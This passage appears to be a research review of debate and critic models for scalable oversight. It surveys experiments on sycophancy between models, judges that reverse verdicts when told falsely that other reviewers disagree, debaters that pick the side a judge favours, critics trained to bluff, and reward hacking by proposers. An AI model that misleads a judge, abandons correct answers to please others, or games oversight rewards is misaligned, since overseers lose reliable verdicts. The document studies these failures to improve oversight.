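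Another concern is that the critic and the proposer are the same model, so every reward for a successful bluff changes the weights that will later write answers for users. Kenton and colleagues raise a similar worry when explaining why debate is needed. They suggest that a model often rewarded because of supervision mistakes might come to act as though the ends justify the means. Debate is supposed to prevent those mistakes for the proposer, but the critic's rewards can encourage the same behaviour. In the main debate runs, the proposer's solutions did not show the hacking seen without a critic, which is mildly reassuring, though these were only solutions to maths problems. The researchers did not compare these runs with ones in which the two roles had separate weights. They mention separate weights as a way to stop the roles interfering with each other's learning, but this would take twice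 the memory.

People may also read some of the critiques. Kenton and colleagues suggest sometimes running the full debate after deployment to catch bad behaviour, and they expect people to audit the results of debate training. Someone reading a critique for either purpose would be relying on a model that had learned to call sound solutions wrong. All three experiments used AI judges, so they did not test how such critiques affect people.

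## Critics and judges that give way too easily

Training can teach a critic never to concede, but models also fail by conceding too readily. They can be sycophantic towards one another as well as towards users, and the failure looks different in each role. With the program that averages a list of numbers, it could look like this:

- The critic notices that an empty list causes a crash, but approves the program because the user says it has worked for years.
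- The proposer has already handled the empty list. When the critic wrongly insists that the program crashes, the proposer apologises and rewrites correct code.
- A debater reads that the judge likes short programs, so it argues against a check for empty lists that it would otherwise recommend.
- The judge confirms the crash and rejects the program, then reverses its verdict on hearing that three other reviewers approved it.

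A model should change its mind when it meets a better argument, so researchers can't measure sycophancy just by counting changes.

### Agreeable and disagreeable debaters

*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) defines sycophancy between models as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of a model's assigned task. In its experiments, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B answered multiple-choice questions in groups of two or three and read one another's answers over five rounds. In some runs, a judge then chose among the answers.

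Their main measure, the disagreement collapse rate, covers questions on which the models initially disagreed and at least one was right. It is the share of those questions on which the models don't all end up agreeing on the right answer or, if there is a judge, on which the judge picks a wrong one. If two models start with 100 such disagreements and settle 20 correctly, the rate is 80%. Without a judge, the rate also counts debates where both sides hold firm, so a high rate can reflect stubbornness as well as sycophancy.

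Yao and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini score each model from 0 (independent reasoning) to 100 (purely echoing others). Models with higher scores abandoned right answers in debate more often (a correlation of 0.90). Some of that correlation is built in, because they had instructed GPT-5-mini to look for answers that changed to match someone else's.

When Qwen debated Llama on common-sense questions without a judge, 80% of the disagreements in which one model was right collapsed to the wrong answer. Accuracy was 81.0%, compared with 85.5% for the better model alone. Adding a judge raised accuracy to 86.5% and lowered the collapse rate to 36%. Choosing between the two answers at random would give a collapse rate of 50%, so the judge was only moderately better than chance.

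The researchers then used prompts to set each debater's agreeableness at one of eight levels, from "troublemaker" to "peacemaker". Two Qwen debaters were least accurate, at 82.0%, when both were peacemakers. Their best combination reached 83.9%, only slightly above the 83.6% they scored without these prompts. The best groups generally mixed agreeable and disagreeable debaters, which Yao and colleagues recommend. But when Qwen debated Llama on the common-sense questions, two troublemakers were the most accurate, at 82.1%.

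These gains are small enough to be luck, since the researchers used the same questions to pick the best of dozens of combinations and to compare them. The evidence against groups of only peacemakers is more consistent. Changing the judge's agreeableness in the same way made little difference.

### Right answers lost in discussion

A group can beat a single model just by voting, so comparing discussion with a vote on the first answers shows its value more clearly. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* makes this comparison for groups of three drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. On common-sense questions, two rounds of discussion lowered accuracy in all ten combinations of models, by 0.8 to 8 points. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, discussion lowered accuracy in seven of the ten, and one group fell from 40% to 28%. On school maths problems, it raised accuracy in six of the ten,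 perhaps because models can check one another's arithmetic.

Overall, the models changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other model shared it.

The researchers tried to prevent this with a prompt. Political scientists have found that people give less partisan answers to factual questions when they earn money for being right, so the prompt promised each model a payoff of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and told it to maximise the total. This did not significantly reduce how often the models abandoned right answers, and in many cases they abandoned them more often. The models may already have been trying to answer correctly and using the other answers as evidence. If so, telling them that correctness matters gives them no reason to favour their own answers.

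Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, separated the effect of reading other answers from the effect of having another try. Ten copies of a model answered a problem, revised their answers twice and then voted. Before each revision, the copies read the other nine copies' answers, read solutions to unrelated problems, or read only their own previous answer. The results below are for GSM-Hard, a set of school maths problems with unusually large numbers:

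| Model | Accuracy after discussion | Accuracy after unrelated solutions | Accuracy after revising alone | Right answers dropped in discussion | Majority answer adopted in discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% | 6.9% | 73.4% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% | 70.0% | 26.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% | 10.9% | 58.4% |

Ministral's copies dropped 70% of their right answers after reading one another's work. The extra text seems to have disrupted their reasoning. This does not look like sycophancy, because the copies seldom adopted the majority answer and agreed with one another less than when they revised alone.

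Conformity was more common on a set of difficult exam questions, mostly in science and mathematics, where Qwen's copies adopted the majority answer 85.5% of the time. Adopting the majority answer isn't always an error, since the majority can be right, but here the team scored lower after discussion (60.7%) than after revising alone (66.7%). On GSM-Hard, Qwen's copies adopted the majority answer 69% of the time even when they saw only two other answers.

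Discussion used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as revising alone. Llama's differences were not statistically significant. All three models are small, so larger models may give way less easily.

### Proposers that give in to criticism

In those experiments, a model could learn something from the other answers. *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied criticism that prompts a model to think again without hinting at the answer. After criticism, Qwen3-Max corrected a wrong answer on 4.65% of biology questions and abandoned a right one on 6.98%. It had first been right on about half the questions, so it abandoned about one in seven of its right answers. The percentages fit a test of 172 questions, with 8 answers corrected and 12 right ones abandoned, so the net loss could easily be due to chance. On chemistry and earth science questions, the same model improved slightly after criticism.

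Xu and colleagues then trained smaller models with a reward that depends on both the first and the revised answer:

| First answer | Revised answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 |
| Right | Right | 0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | −1 |

Compared with leaving the answer unchanged, fixing a wrong answer gains 1.1 and spoiling a right one loses 1.6. The proposer in the earlier example fixes 20% of wrong answers and spoils 40% of right ones when it revises. With these gains and losses, revising is better for it only when the chance that the answer is wrong is above 74%, up from 67%.

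The feedback during training was randomly hostile, neutral or supportive. Xu and colleagues argue that a model trained only on hostile feedback could learn to change its answer whenever it is criticized, while one trained only on supportive feedback could learn never to change it. When training includes both, the tone of the feedback doesn't help the model predict whether it should change its answer.

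The average results for a 9-billion-parameter model on three sets of science questions were:

| Version | Wrong answers fixed (% of all questions) | Right answers spoiled (% of all questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Reward for the final answer only | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Reward for the change, with extra weight on the revision | 8.1 | 1.7 |
| The same, plus a second model that settles the final answer | 13.5 | 4.6 |

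Rewarding only the final answer made the model change its mind more often without making it better at choosing when. The new reward increased useful changes and reduced harmful ones. With the second model, both kinds of change increased, though useful changes still far outnumbered harmful ones. The new reward needs answer keys, which all the questions had.

### Debaters that argue what the judge wants to hear

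A debater can give way before the argument starts by choosing the side it expects the judge to favour. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, using moral dilemmas and other contested questions. They first asked four models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, for their views several times in different words, and kept 145 questions that the models answered consistently. They then told each model to persuade a judge, described the judge as someone likely to disagree with it, and let it choose a side. For example, a model that put duty above retribution might face a vindictive judge who favoured vigilante justice.

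All four models switched sides much more often when they had a description of the judge than when they had none. The prompt told them to win, so they were arguably following instructions. A critic rewarded for persuading its judge has the same incentive to win, and information about the judge's opinions would help it do so.

The models were more persuasive when they argued for their original view. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was told to be objective and did not play the character in the description. It also tended to reach the same verdict on a question whoever was arguing, with average agreement of 78% to 86% depending on the format. It may have shared the debaters' original opinions, which would have made those opinions easier to defend.

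When GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments without being told the debating models' views, it rated arguments against those views as clearer and more relevant. A polished argument is therefore poor evidence that the debater would have made the same argument to a different judge.

### Judges that reverse their verdicts

In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta challenged the verdicts of nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judges decided, for example, whether a reply was unsafe or whether an AI had written a passage. They gave either one of two verdicts or a score from 1 to 5. The researchers then pushed back for up to ten turns, whether or not the verdict was right. The table shows the share of verdicts that had changed, counting only moves of at least two points on the five-point scale:

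| Challenge | Two verdicts, first turn | Two verdicts, tenth turn | Five-point scale, first turn | Five-point scale, tenth turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0% | 26.7% | 0.5% | 12.3% |
| Counterargument | 19.4% | 24.0% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| Appeal to an expert | 21.5% | 26.0% | 6.2% | 12.7% |
| False claim that other reviewers disagree | 32.3% | 43.5% | 22.0% | 39.6% |
| Mixture of these | 21.7% | 37.1% | 8.5% | 23.7% |
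| Another model that adapts its arguments | 30.5% | 54.5% | 10.2% | 44.5% |

Citing invented reviewers was the most effective opening, although it gave the judge nothing to check. Repeating that claim also worked better than alternating it with other tactics. A model that could adapt its arguments became more effective than repetition only later in the conversation.

Asking a judge the same question again is a poor test of whether it will keep its verdict under pressure. Repeating the question, adding random characters to the prompt or swapping the order of two arguments changed only 2–9% of verdicts. Claude Opus 4.6 changed the fewest verdicts on those tests (2%), but changed 44% under sustained pressure.

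Where the researchers knew the right answer, 56–63% of the changes under scripted challenges were for the worse, as were 70% of those caused by the adaptive model. They conclude that sycophancy overpowers accurate reassessment, but the judges may simply have been unable to tell good challenges from bad ones. If 60% of a judge's first verdicts are right and it reverses verdicts at random, 60% of the reversals will be mistakes, even if it has no particular tendency to abandon correct verdicts. Under either explanation, a judge that is right more often than not loses accuracy.

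The researchers chose borderline cases. On an ordinary sample from one of the datasets, the share of verdicts changed by scripted challenges was 5 to 13 points lower, though the adaptive model did about as well as before. Most AI judges now give one verdict and are never challenged on it. The danger is greater in systems that allow appeals, such as automated content moderation.

### What developers ask of their models

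OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. When OpenAI expanded the document in early 2025, The Decoder quoted its aim that models act like "a firm sounding board" for ideas, "rather than a sponge that doles out praise". In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks them to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic" and to point out things people may not want to hear.

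Both companies ask for frankness, which is different from harshness. A frank critic reports the crash on an empty list even if the programmer will be disappointed, and if the program works, it says so plainly. Neither company's aim specifies how sure a critic should be before it reports a flaw.

### Why a harsher critic is no cure

Telling a critic to be harsh can lower the amount of evidence it needs to report a flaw without making it any better at recognising one. Take the imaginary critic that catches 80% of flawed answers and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. By the measure of discrimination from signal detection theory, a critic that catches 90% and wrongly flags 20% is exactly as good at telling them apart. With 1,000 answers, 200 of them flawed, the two critics would do as follows:

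| | Original critic | Harsher critic |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers flagged | 160 | 180 |
| Sound answers flagged | 80 | 160 |
| Share of flags that are right | 67% | 53% |

The harsher critic finds 20 more flawed answers but raises 80 more false alarms. If only 50 of the 1,000 answers were flawed, it would find five more and raise 95 more false alarms. The extra false alarms might be worth it if a missed flaw could be disastrous and someone could check every flag. Otherwise, a judge who keeps finding nothing wrong may start ignoring the critic, even when it is right. A proposer that gives in easily may also rewrite the sound answers.

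Training can produce the same trade-off, as it did when Xi and colleagues trained critics that were overly conservative or overly aggressive. Xu and colleagues found a similar limit when they varied the penalty for failing to correct a wrong answer. A penalty of 0.1 led to more corrections than no penalty, but 0.4 led to far fewer corrections and more cases where a right answer became wrong.

### Judging before hearing other opinions

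A better precaution is to have the critic examine the answer and record a verdict before it sees other critics' reviews, the user's opinion or any description of what the judge believes. The strongest support comes from Bertalanič and Fortuna, whose models did as well or better when they revised without seeing one another's answers. Their models were small and were solving problems, so a large critic may not benefit to the same degree.

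Separate first verdicts also help identify doubtful cases. In *Jagged Judges*, the more the nine judges agreed before any challenge, the less likely a verdict was to change later. Agreement among the judges was more strongly correlated with whether a verdict changed than a single judge's consistency when asked again (0.59 versus 0.42 on average). When the first verdicts are split, sending the answer to a person or running a test makes more sense than letting the models talk until they agree.

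A critic or judge should be able to change its first verdict, since more than a third of the changes under scripted challenges were improvements. A system could keep both verdicts and require the critic or judge to name the new evidence behind any change. Being told that three reviewers disagree about the averaging program gives the judge no evidence about the code. But if someone points to a line that returns zero for an empty list, the judge can run the program and should change its verdict if the line works.

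## Tests of whether critiques and debates lead judges to the right answer

The most direct way to test a critic or a debate is to give judges questions with known answers and see whether the critique or debate helps them answer correctly more often. Almost all the debaters in these experiments were ordinary models not trained to win debates. Training changes what debaters write, so the results may not carry over to trained critics.

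### The first experiments

Early tests mostly used reading-comprehension questions about long passages. According to the literature review in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates did not help people answer such questions. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger models also helped weaker judges in this setup, and that judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

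Khan's finding, which seems to contradict the worry that persuasion misleads judges, comes from favourable conditions. Two debaters opposed each other, both could quote a passage that settled the question, and the judge could tell which quotations were genuine. A debater defending the right answer has more genuine quotations to choose from, so better persuasion may help that debater more than the opponent. Judges also started near chance, so almost any relevant quotation gave them new information. The result doesn't imply that a judge should trust a persuasive critic who has no opponent or whose quotations nobody checks.

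The advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can read the passage too. Elasky and colleagues think this suggests that some of the benefit came from finding evidence for the judge, not from helping it check an argument. Kenton and colleagues (2024) added mathematics, coding and logic problems in which nothing was hidden from the judge. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on these problems, and debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered without help. It could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

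### People judging contested claims

Judges often have opinions before a debate starts. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested whether debate can help such judges, using 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views on the pandemic and 34 sceptics, chosen from 650 candidates.

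Participants gave a first verdict on a claim, spent three rounds with GPT-4o and then gave a final verdict. In a debate, one copy of the model argued that the claim was true and another that it was false. In consultancy, the assigned side was right about half of the time. Judges could ask questions in both arrangements, and the models had reference sources to cite. There were 448 sessions of each kind, and the share of correct verdicts changed as follows:

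| Judges | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate clearly beat consultancy among mainstream judges. Sceptics improved with both, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

When a lone consultant argued for a wrong answer, judges who had started with the right one kept it only 49% of the time. Among mainstream judges, the figure was 40%. Mainstream judges switched from right to wrong in 23% of consultancy sessions but only 9% of debates.

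People's confidence was also less well calibrated after consultancy than after debate, with Brier scores of 0.335 and 0.231 respectively (lower is better). A judge who stated 50% every time would have scored 0.25, better than people did after consultancy.

### People judging unfamiliar science

The October 2026 experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* covered ten subjects that, unlike COVID-19, most people know little about, such as 3D-printed organs and supersonic aircraft. For each subject, the researchers wrote a true and a false general belief, then ten pairs of specific statements, with one statement in each pair fitting each belief. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it paid for exploratory research and gave up. Someone who thinks reliable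 supersonic aircraft have never existed will probably find the false statement more plausible.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. They wrote at the same time, so neither had the advantage of replying last. Each participant judged one debate.

The researchers collected 507 human judgements across five conditions, but the main result comes from 92 people. The share of them who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Nineteen people switched from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. Among the 80 people who dealt with a consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. But their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, a bigger increase than after debate.

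The debate group's improvement is statistically significant, but the group started below the 50% that guessing would give, and with only 92 people its final score is not clearly better than guessing. The nine-point difference between the final scores of the debate and consultancy groups could easily be due to chance in groups of this size. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves, and no subject expert checked them.

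Most of the improvement came from people who held the false general belief. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so they were still wrong more often than right. Accuracy among people who held the true belief rose from 62% to 70%.

Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same subject. They were right 58.4% of the time, about the same as people who answered the debated question. The researchers suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions, but 58.4% was not significantly better than chance.

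People's confidence after a debate was somewhat useful for predicting whether they were right. Across the debate and deliberation conditions, people were right 75% of the time when their confidence was at least 85, compared with 61% of the time overall. Their confidence was that high for only 28% of judgements, so a developer who relied on these would need another way to settle the rest.

### AI judges

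AI judges in the same experiments had less to learn, because they had probably seen the facts in training. Without any instructions about what to believe, they scored as follows:

| AI judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
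| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Gemma, the smallest of these models, answered many questions correctly on its own but got them wrong after reading two sides argue about them. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell with a consultant, from 84.4% to 76.6%.

To imitate judges with mistaken opinions, the researchers told the judge models to hold either the true or the false general belief. Debate then improved GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.8% to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 50.3% to 60.1%, but it lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13% to 8% when that model was told to hold false beliefs. These results are hard to interpret because the prompt told judges both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave them strong reasons. A model that keeps its answer may only be giving more weight to the first instruction.

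Rahman and colleagues found that AI judges imitating people of particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 69.8% for AI judges without personas and 70.1% for people. Personas may therefore help on some questions, but the later experiments give no reason to expect them to help in general.

### Panels of judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested majority voting by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counting their votes. The groups never met. Majority voting was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When votes counted in proportion to the judges' confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest final accuracy for people in any condition.

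Discussion did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In another condition, two to four people read a debate, gave their verdicts, and then discussed the question in a chat room for up to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Among people who discussed the question with two AI models, accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not a significant change.

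Panels of AI judges did worse when they had to agree. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, assigned a mix of true and false beliefs, were right 49.0% of the time after the debate and 44.0% after reaching a consensus. Even when most of the panel held the true belief, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. Judges in the minority gave up their answer 54% of the time when the panel had to agree and 25% of the time when it didn't.

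In panels of identical models that could disagree, judges in the minority abandoned a right answer 26% of the time and a wrong one 18% of the time. In panels of different models, minority judges abandoned wrong answers more often than right ones. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of panels made up of seven copies of one model fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The judges in mixed panels had different assigned personas as well as different models, so either might explain the benefit. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven made no reliable difference.

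### A critic that may agree

In the experiments so far, each debater had to defend an assigned statement. Elasky and colleagues instead let a strong model write its own answer, then had another copy of that model say in a critique whether it agreed. A weaker judge with full access to the problem, the answer and the critique decided whether the answer was right. The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where a model has to work out from a few examples the rule that turns one grid into another, then apply it to a new grid.

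Their measure, macro-F1, keeps a judge from scoring well by approving every answer. It is the average of two F1 scores (each the harmonic mean of precision and recall), one for right answers and one for wrong answers. If 60.8% of answers are right, a judge that approves every answer has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378, because its F1 is 0.756 for right answers and zero for wrong ones.

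The comparison was open consultancy, in which the model defended its own answer without a critic. The last two columns cover a sample of correct verdicts and give the share in which the judge did some checking of its own:

| Debaters / judge | Task | Gain from debate (macro-F1 points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
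| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant, but the last two results are not. A simpler prompt for the judge reduced the gain for the larger Qwen pair to 7.3 points, so Elasky and colleagues give the range as 7 to 16 points.

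Where debate helped, it was mainly because judges approved fewer wrong answers. These approvals fell from 16.0% to 8.7% of all verdicts for the larger Qwen pair, from 18.3% to 8.3% for Gemini and from 27.7% to 18.5% for Claude. The share of verdicts that rejected a right answer barely changed.

#### Two conditions for a gain

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can without a critique, and if the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

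The first condition requires more than being better at checking an answer than at producing one. All the debaters had that advantage, but the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge at classifying answers, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better than its judge, so neither had much to add to its judge's own assessment.

One programming problem illustrates the second condition. The task was to build a tree with n points whose branch sizes added up to a given sum. The smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, but the program rejected only sums below n. Without a critic, the judge traced the examples in the problem statement and approved the program. After the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge tried its own case, with three points and a requested sum of 3. It rejected the program because the resulting tree would have a sum of 5.

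The gpt-oss judge did the opposite with a program that printed 4 instead of 1 when the input was zero. The critic named the failing input but wrongly said that the program would print 0. The judge replied that the program had a special rule for zero, though it had none, and approved it with 99% confidence.

The evidence for the second condition is weaker than the table suggests. Claude Opus decided from the transcripts whether each judge had done its own checking, and nobody compared its decisions with a person's. Both conditions failed on the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show whether a judge that checks carefully would have benefited from those critics. Elasky and colleagues also acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

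Their later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), gives another reason for doubt. The larger Qwen pair's judge had a recall of 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of the drop may be because critics tend to fail on harder problems. But the post concludes that judges are probably rubber-stamping the critic much of the time. Their prompt tells them to verify the answer themselves, but a judge can trace a program step by step and still reach the conclusion the critic gave it.

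A judge that follows its critic will repeat the critic's mistakes. The critics endorsed a wrong answer in 7–20% of all cases. They objected to a right answer in under 2% of puzzle cases but in 3–11% of code cases. Elasky and colleagues think it is easier to make a false account of how a program runs plausible than a false claim about a puzzle, because the judge can't run the program but can compare the puzzle claim with several worked examples.

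#### One critique did most of the work

In the full debates, the proposer and critic each gave two more speeches after the critic's first assessment. Removing these speeches made no measurable difference for the three pairings that benefited. The judge reached the same verdict with and without them in 94–99% of cases. For the larger Qwen pair, a single critique used about 31,000 tokens per problem and a full debate about 60,000.

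This supports the simpler arrangement of checking a finished answer with a critique and no replies, at least when the critic is free to agree and has no incentive to mislead the judge. Replies may matter more once critics have learned to make false accusations, as they did for the weakened judge in Kenton and colleagues' training experiment.

### Is consultancy a fair comparison?

Debate can look good because it is compared with consultancy, which is a weak baseline. If the consultant is assigned the wrong answer half of the time, a judge who trusts the consultant will be wrong about half of the time.

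The results from Rahman and colleagues make it possible to estimate how much this matters. Judges ended up right in 84% of sessions with a consultant who defended the right answer, and in 37% of sessions with one who defended the wrong answer. If the consultant is right with probability c, and judges respond in the same way, their accuracy is

0.84c + 0.37(1 − c).

This reaches debate's 70.1% when c is about 0.70, so a consultant that was right more than 70% of the time would have done at least as well as the debates. The comparison suits a worst case, but it doesn't show that debate would beat an ordinary assistant that is usually right.

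Open consultancy removes this handicap, yet the judge's own weaknesses can still lower the baseline. Elasky and colleagues repeated the larger Qwen pair's judging with a stronger judge and with a simpler prompt. The original prompt warned the judge that the proposer's defence was biased and told it to trace the program itself. The macro-F1 scores were:

| Judge and prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Gain |
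|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 0.140 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 0.073 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 0.033 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 0.019 |

Debate scored about the same in all four versions, but consultancy improved, so debate's lead over it shrank and is no longer statistically significant in the last row. The sceptical instructions had apparently led the smaller judge to invent flaws. In one case it rejected a correct program that both debaters had approved, because of a supposed bug that the line above ruled out. The simpler prompt lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores, though, so simplifying isn't always better.

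When two consultants each wrote and defended their own answer, the larger Qwen pair's judge did no better than with one consultant, and the smaller pair's judge did worse. The critic's benefit therefore doesn't seem to come just from using more computation.

Simply showing the judge the answer, without anyone defending it, can be a tougher baseline than consultancy. The post by Elasky and colleagues adds three pairings on competition maths:

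| Debaters / judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Debate beat consultancy in the first two rows, so the post counts them as successes, but the gpt-oss judge did slightly better with the answer alone. Its score fell when the proposer was allowed to argue, and adding the critic brought it nearly back to where it started. In the last row, full debate was worse than no help. Of the eight pairings in the post, only four score clearly higher with debate than with either alternative, and the margin for the Qwen pair in maths is about five points.

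In a comment on the post, a researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments made two further objections. One was that macro-F1 might favour debate, since it gives higher scores to judges who approve and reject in more balanced proportions, even if they are guessing. Elasky and colleagues replied that judges guessing at the observed approval rates for the larger Qwen pair on code would score 0.498 in debate and 0.487 in consultancy, a far smaller gap than the one measured. They also reported gains in ordinary accuracy, which were smaller than the gains in macro-F1. Accuracy rose by about 11 points for both puzzle pairings and 7.6 for the larger Qwen pair on code. In maths, it rose by 2.5 points for that pair and 5.0 for gpt-oss.

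The commenter also objected that a critic who may agree isn't an adversary, and that the setup is more like an elaborate grader than a debate. Elasky and colleagues accept that it isn't adversarial. Their results are good evidence of how much a judge can gain from a critic that is trying to be right, but weaker evidence of whether a judge can cope with one that is trying to win, which is the case that matters if the models can't be trusted.

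### Why the results differ

Differences in what the judges were missing explain much of the disagreement. In the hidden-passage experiments, the debaters had decisive evidence and the judge had none, so a genuine quotation could settle the question. The code and puzzle judges had all the evidence but could overlook important parts of it. A critic can help such a judge only if it finds flaws the judge would miss. On the science questions, most AI judges already knew the answer, and the debate presented them with a convincing argument for the wrong one.

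A very weak judge, such as Gemma 3 4B, can't tell which argument is better. A judge as strong as the critic has little left to gain, so upgrading the Qwen judge removed most of debate's advantage. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* suggests that debate works best when the judge is moderately weaker than the debaters, but describes this as tentative because its experiments never varied that gap directly. Human judges don't fit the pattern neatly, since they were probably the furthest behind the debaters and still improved.

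A judge's ability to solve a problem is also a poor guide to how well it can use a critique. Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of the puzzles alone but gained 14 points from debate, while Qwen3-4B solved 52% of the programming problems and gained nothing. Gemini could compare each claim with the worked examples, whereas Qwen had to follow code it couldn't run.

Being able to check a few facts doesn't always help either. In a small 2026 experiment, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated questions about invented worlds. The debaters had a description of the world. The judge didn't, but it could ask another model whether the description supported particular claims. A judge of the same size as the debaters picked the dishonest side in 1.9% of debates when it could ask no questions, 9.4% when it could ask two, and 5.3% when it could ask five. In a smaller set of 39 debates with 20 questions, it made no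 mistakes.

The judge sometimes asked about a claim by the honest side that went slightly beyond the text. The other model called the claim false, and the judge lost faith in an argument that was mostly right. At other times, the judge confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest side and then trusted the rest of its case. A critic can reduce this risk by telling the judge which claim would settle the question, so that a judge with only one or two checks uses them on that claim.

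Elasky and colleagues recommend that developers first test a critic on a small set of answers already known to be right or wrong, and use debate only if the critic classifies them better than the judge does alone. This is easy for code with reliable tests. For a research proposal or a policy report, experts would first need to agree on which answers were right, and one of the main reasons developers want a critic is that such labels are hard to get.

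## Rules meant to make accuracy pay better than rhetoric

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) distinguishes two ways to think about scalable oversight. Researchers can look for a training method that makes honesty the model's best policy, or for a way to catch the model's false statements while people are using it. Rewarding a critic whenever the judge rejects an answer serves neither aim well, because a false objection can bring as much reward as a true one. Researchers have proposed changing what the critic is rewarded for, when it speaks, how the judge reads its criticism and whether the two sides compete, but they have tested few of these changes separately.

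### What the critic earns

In the Gemini and Qwen training experiments, whatever the proposer lost, the critic gained. Elasky and colleagues outline different rewards in a reply to a comment on their post. They don't give amounts, but with one point for each reward or penalty, the rule would work like this:

| | Judge accepts the answer | Judge rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Critic agrees with the answer | Nothing for either side | Both lose a point |
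| Critic disputes the answer | Proposer gains a point, critic loses one | Critic gains a point, proposer loses one |

Both sides can be right under this rule, though neither earns anything for it. Suppose the judge would reject the answer with probability a if the critic objected and b if the critic agreed. In the ordinary contest, objecting pays whenever a is greater than b. Under the new rule, objecting earns 2a − 1 on average and agreeing earns −b, so objecting pays only when

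a > (1 − b) / 2.

When a program is sound and the judge would approve it if the critic agreed, a complaint that wins one vote in eight helps the critic in the ordinary contest but loses it 0.75 points under this rule. A complaint that wins six votes in eight still gains it half a point, so the rule discourages weak bluffs but rewards strong ones.

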